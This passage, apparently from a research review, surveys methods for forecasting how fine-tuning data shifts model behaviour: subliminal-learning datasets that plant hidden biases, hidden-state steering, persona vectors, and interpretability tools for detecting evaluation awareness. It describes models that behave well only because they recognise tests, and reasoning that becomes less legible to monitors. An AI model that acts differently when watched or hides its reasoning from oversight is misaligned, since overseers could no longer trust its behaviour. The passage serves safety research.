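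The highest score for any fault correlated at 0.79 with the number of faults that increased, and it had far more weight in the formula than the score for the particular fault. Reading the data therefore seems more useful for predicting whether a dataset will increase faults than for predicting which ones.

The probabilities themselves were only moderately informative. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the fault increased and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Faults increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would score about 0.172 (0.22 × 0.78). The method scored 0.134, about a fifth lower. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four pieces of information without the formula, it ranked the cases almost as well but scored 0.206, worse than always forecasting 22%.

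These results cover only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time, and multiple-choice answers may not match behaviour in conversation. The researchers also used their forecasts to remove suspect examples from ordinary chat data. Removing them often reduced bad answers to the multiple-choice questions, but in longer conversations with GPT-4.1 the benefit was too small to distinguish from noise.

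The forecaster didn't see the test results. Publishing the forecasts before anyone trained the models would have been a stronger check, because researchers can adjust a method to suit results that already exist.

### Running the data through the model before training

An auditor can only report patterns it can see, and in subliminal learning the training data seem unrelated to the bias the model learns. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used datasets that covertly favoured pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. People and language models had already filtered out anything that seemed related to these subjects. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found any sign of the bias, although GPT-4o's instructions explained subliminal learning and listed themes to look for.

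Their own method uses the hidden state, a long list of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. It has four steps:

1. Run each training example through the model before fine-tuning, and record every layer's hidden state at the last word or word fragment.
2. Average these hidden states over the dataset, which gives one list, h, for each layer.
3. Ask the same model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is. While it answers, replace each layer's hidden state a with a + αh, where α sets the strength of the push.
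4. Count how often the answers mention pandas. This is the forecast.

Forecasting doesn't change the model's weights. Forecasting the effect of the panda data on Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds on one processor, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. The table shows how often that model named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
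| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but missed most of the increase. The same happened with pandas in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where the forecast was 23.2% and the actual figure was 63.4%.

The forecast for New York got even the direction of the change wrong. But fine-tuning on ordinary data, without the hidden preference, also reduced the model's preference for New York, to 0.8%. So the biased data may have favoured New York slightly, as the method predicted, but another effect of fine-tuning outweighed this. An average of the training data can't be expected to capture changes that almost any fine-tuning would cause.

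The choice of α is another weakness. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and kept the one that gave the strongest effect while the answers still made sense. Since α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, this search is biased towards forecasting an increase and could hardly ever forecast a fall. It also gives no principled estimate of the effect's size. With α at 2, the Reagan forecast was 17.6% whether the average came from 4 examples or 256, so the shortfall wasn't due to a lack of data. It is more likely due to the method pushing the model only once, whereas fine-tuning on 8,747 examples makes many updates that build on one another.

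The method overestimated some risks. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions that never mentioned safety raised Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe responses to adversarial prompts from 40.75% to 44.85%, but the forecast was 52.10%. For a second set of harmless instructions, which did discuss safety, adding the average with α set to 2 gave an unsafe response rate of 47.25%, and subtracting it gave 48.00%. If the average represented a push towards unsafe behaviour, subtracting it should have made the model safer, so part of that forecast may come from disturbing the model rather than from the data. Subtracting the first set's average had almost no effect, so this doubt doesn't apply equally to every result.

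### Persona vectors

An average over a dataset mixes together its subject, its style and any hidden preferences. A persona vector is meant to isolate one trait, such as flattery, as a direction in the model's hidden states. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and *Persona Matters* (2026) gives a version of the procedure. Researchers write five instructions that encourage the trait and five that encourage its opposite. The model answers 20 questions under both kinds of instruction, and a second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. The persona vector, v, is the average hidden state for the remaining answers with the trait minus the average for those with its opposite. Both sets use the same questions, so most of the effect of their subject cancels out.

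Forecasting requires a comparison between each training response and the response the model would have given to the same prompt. We subtract the hidden state for the model's own response from that for the training response, average the differences over the dataset, and project the result, d, onto the persona vector:

projection = (d · v) ÷ |v|

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and v were (3, 4), which has length 5. If d is (2, 1), the projection is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2, so the data push towards the trait. If d is (4, −3), the projection is zero. The second dataset differs more from the model's usual responses, but not in a way that affects this trait.

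Runjin Chen's team found that movement along a persona vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with changes in the corresponding trait. Measuring that movement requires training the model first, so the correlation isn't a forecast. The team also reported that projecting the training data onto the vector could flag datasets likely to cause unwanted changes before anyone trained on them. In principle, this method can detect data that would shift a trait even when an auditor couldn't tell from reading the text, but only for traits that someone thought to look for.

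Some directions in a model's hidden states last through most of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from early in the pretraining of one 7-billion-parameter model could still strengthen the same traits when researchers added them to the finished model's hidden states. Even if a direction lasts, the effect of the same training data can change. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect switched back and forth as pretraining went on. A forecast made with one saved copy may therefore be wrong for a later one.

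### Scores as a guide to later performance

Forecasting later performance from a model's current scores is much easier, but it worked poorly in a test using reinforcement learning on maths problems. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) chose training problems in seven different ways and compared the reward at the end of training with accuracy on separate tests. Across all runs, the correlation was −0.18, so differences in reward accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Across the averages for the seven ways of choosing problems, the correlation was 0.03.

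This is probably largely because the runs used different problems, so a high reward could just mean easy problems. Training on one selection gave an average reward of 0.775 but slightly lower accuracy on a hard competition test than training on a random selection. Training on another gave an average reward of only 0.265 but produced the best average scores on two easier tests. Low reward didn't always go with better scores, since training on the full set of problems gave the lowest reward, 0.200, and worse results on both of those tests. Reward may still be informative when two runs use the same problems.

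The selection that scored 0.265 was based on an internal measurement. *CircuitLens* identified 46 parts of the network that seemed especially important for reasoning, and picked the problems that activated them least. This helped a 7-billion-parameter model on several tests, but in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the problems that activated those parts most gave better average results on most tests. So an internal measurement can need as much testing in new settings as an ordinary score.

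A model's score on one unfamiliar test is also an unreliable guide to its score on another, as Boglioni and colleagues found with OLMo2. OPT 30B, an older model trained on the same sentence task, scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar version of it and 49.7% on another, where guessing would score 50%. Every model they tested did poorly on at least one version, and the relationship between scores on different unfamiliar tests was no more consistent for larger models.

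### Internal evidence about motives

A model that never cheats in tests may have a motive to be honest, or it may behave well because it recognises the tests. Further tests without cheating can't distinguish these explanations, but examining the model's hidden states might, because only the second explanation requires the model to keep track of whether it is being tested.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to turn a model's hidden states into readable text. One copy of the model is trained to describe a hidden state in words, and a second copy is trained to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so a description that leaves out important information tends to score badly. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release,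 the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, which was necessary because training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even understandable.

The need for such evidence is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

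The strength of the evidence from a model's hidden states depends on the error rates of the tool used to read them. Suppose a tool flags 80% of the runs in which the model thinks it is being tested and 10% of the runs in which it doesn't. A flag then favours the hypothesis that the model thinks it is being tested by a likelihood ratio of 8 (0.8 ÷ 0.1), and the absence of a flag favours the opposite hypothesis by 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2). If the tool detects only 30% of the true cases, with the same false-positive rate, a flag still has a ratio of 3, but the absence of one has a ratio of only about 1.3. A tool that misses most cases can therefore provide useful warnings, but the absence of a warning offers almost no reassurance.

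Measuring those error rates is difficult because researchers need models whose hidden traits they already know. They usually train a trait into a model themselves and call the result a model organism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better when they could read descriptions of its hidden states. But *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) shows that how easily researchers can detect a trait depends on how it was trained in. Generating the training data differently made the trait harder to detect and changed which training methods made it easiest to detect. A tool's success on model organisms may therefore be a poor guide to how often it would detect a motive that arose in ordinary training.

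Even an accurate reading of a model's internals may not identify its motive. A model can recognise that it is being tested when it would have behaved honestly anyway. Researchers could check this by suppressing the part of the hidden state that represents the test and seeing whether the model starts to cheat. A persona vector for power-seeking shows how the model's hidden states change when someone tells it to seek power. The vector is evidence of a goal only if activity along it predicts the model's choices when nobody has told it to seek power.

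Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. That has proved difficult, and Lindsey writes that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team in 2025. Some of Anthropic's monitors for deployed models are already based on tools that translate hidden states into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.
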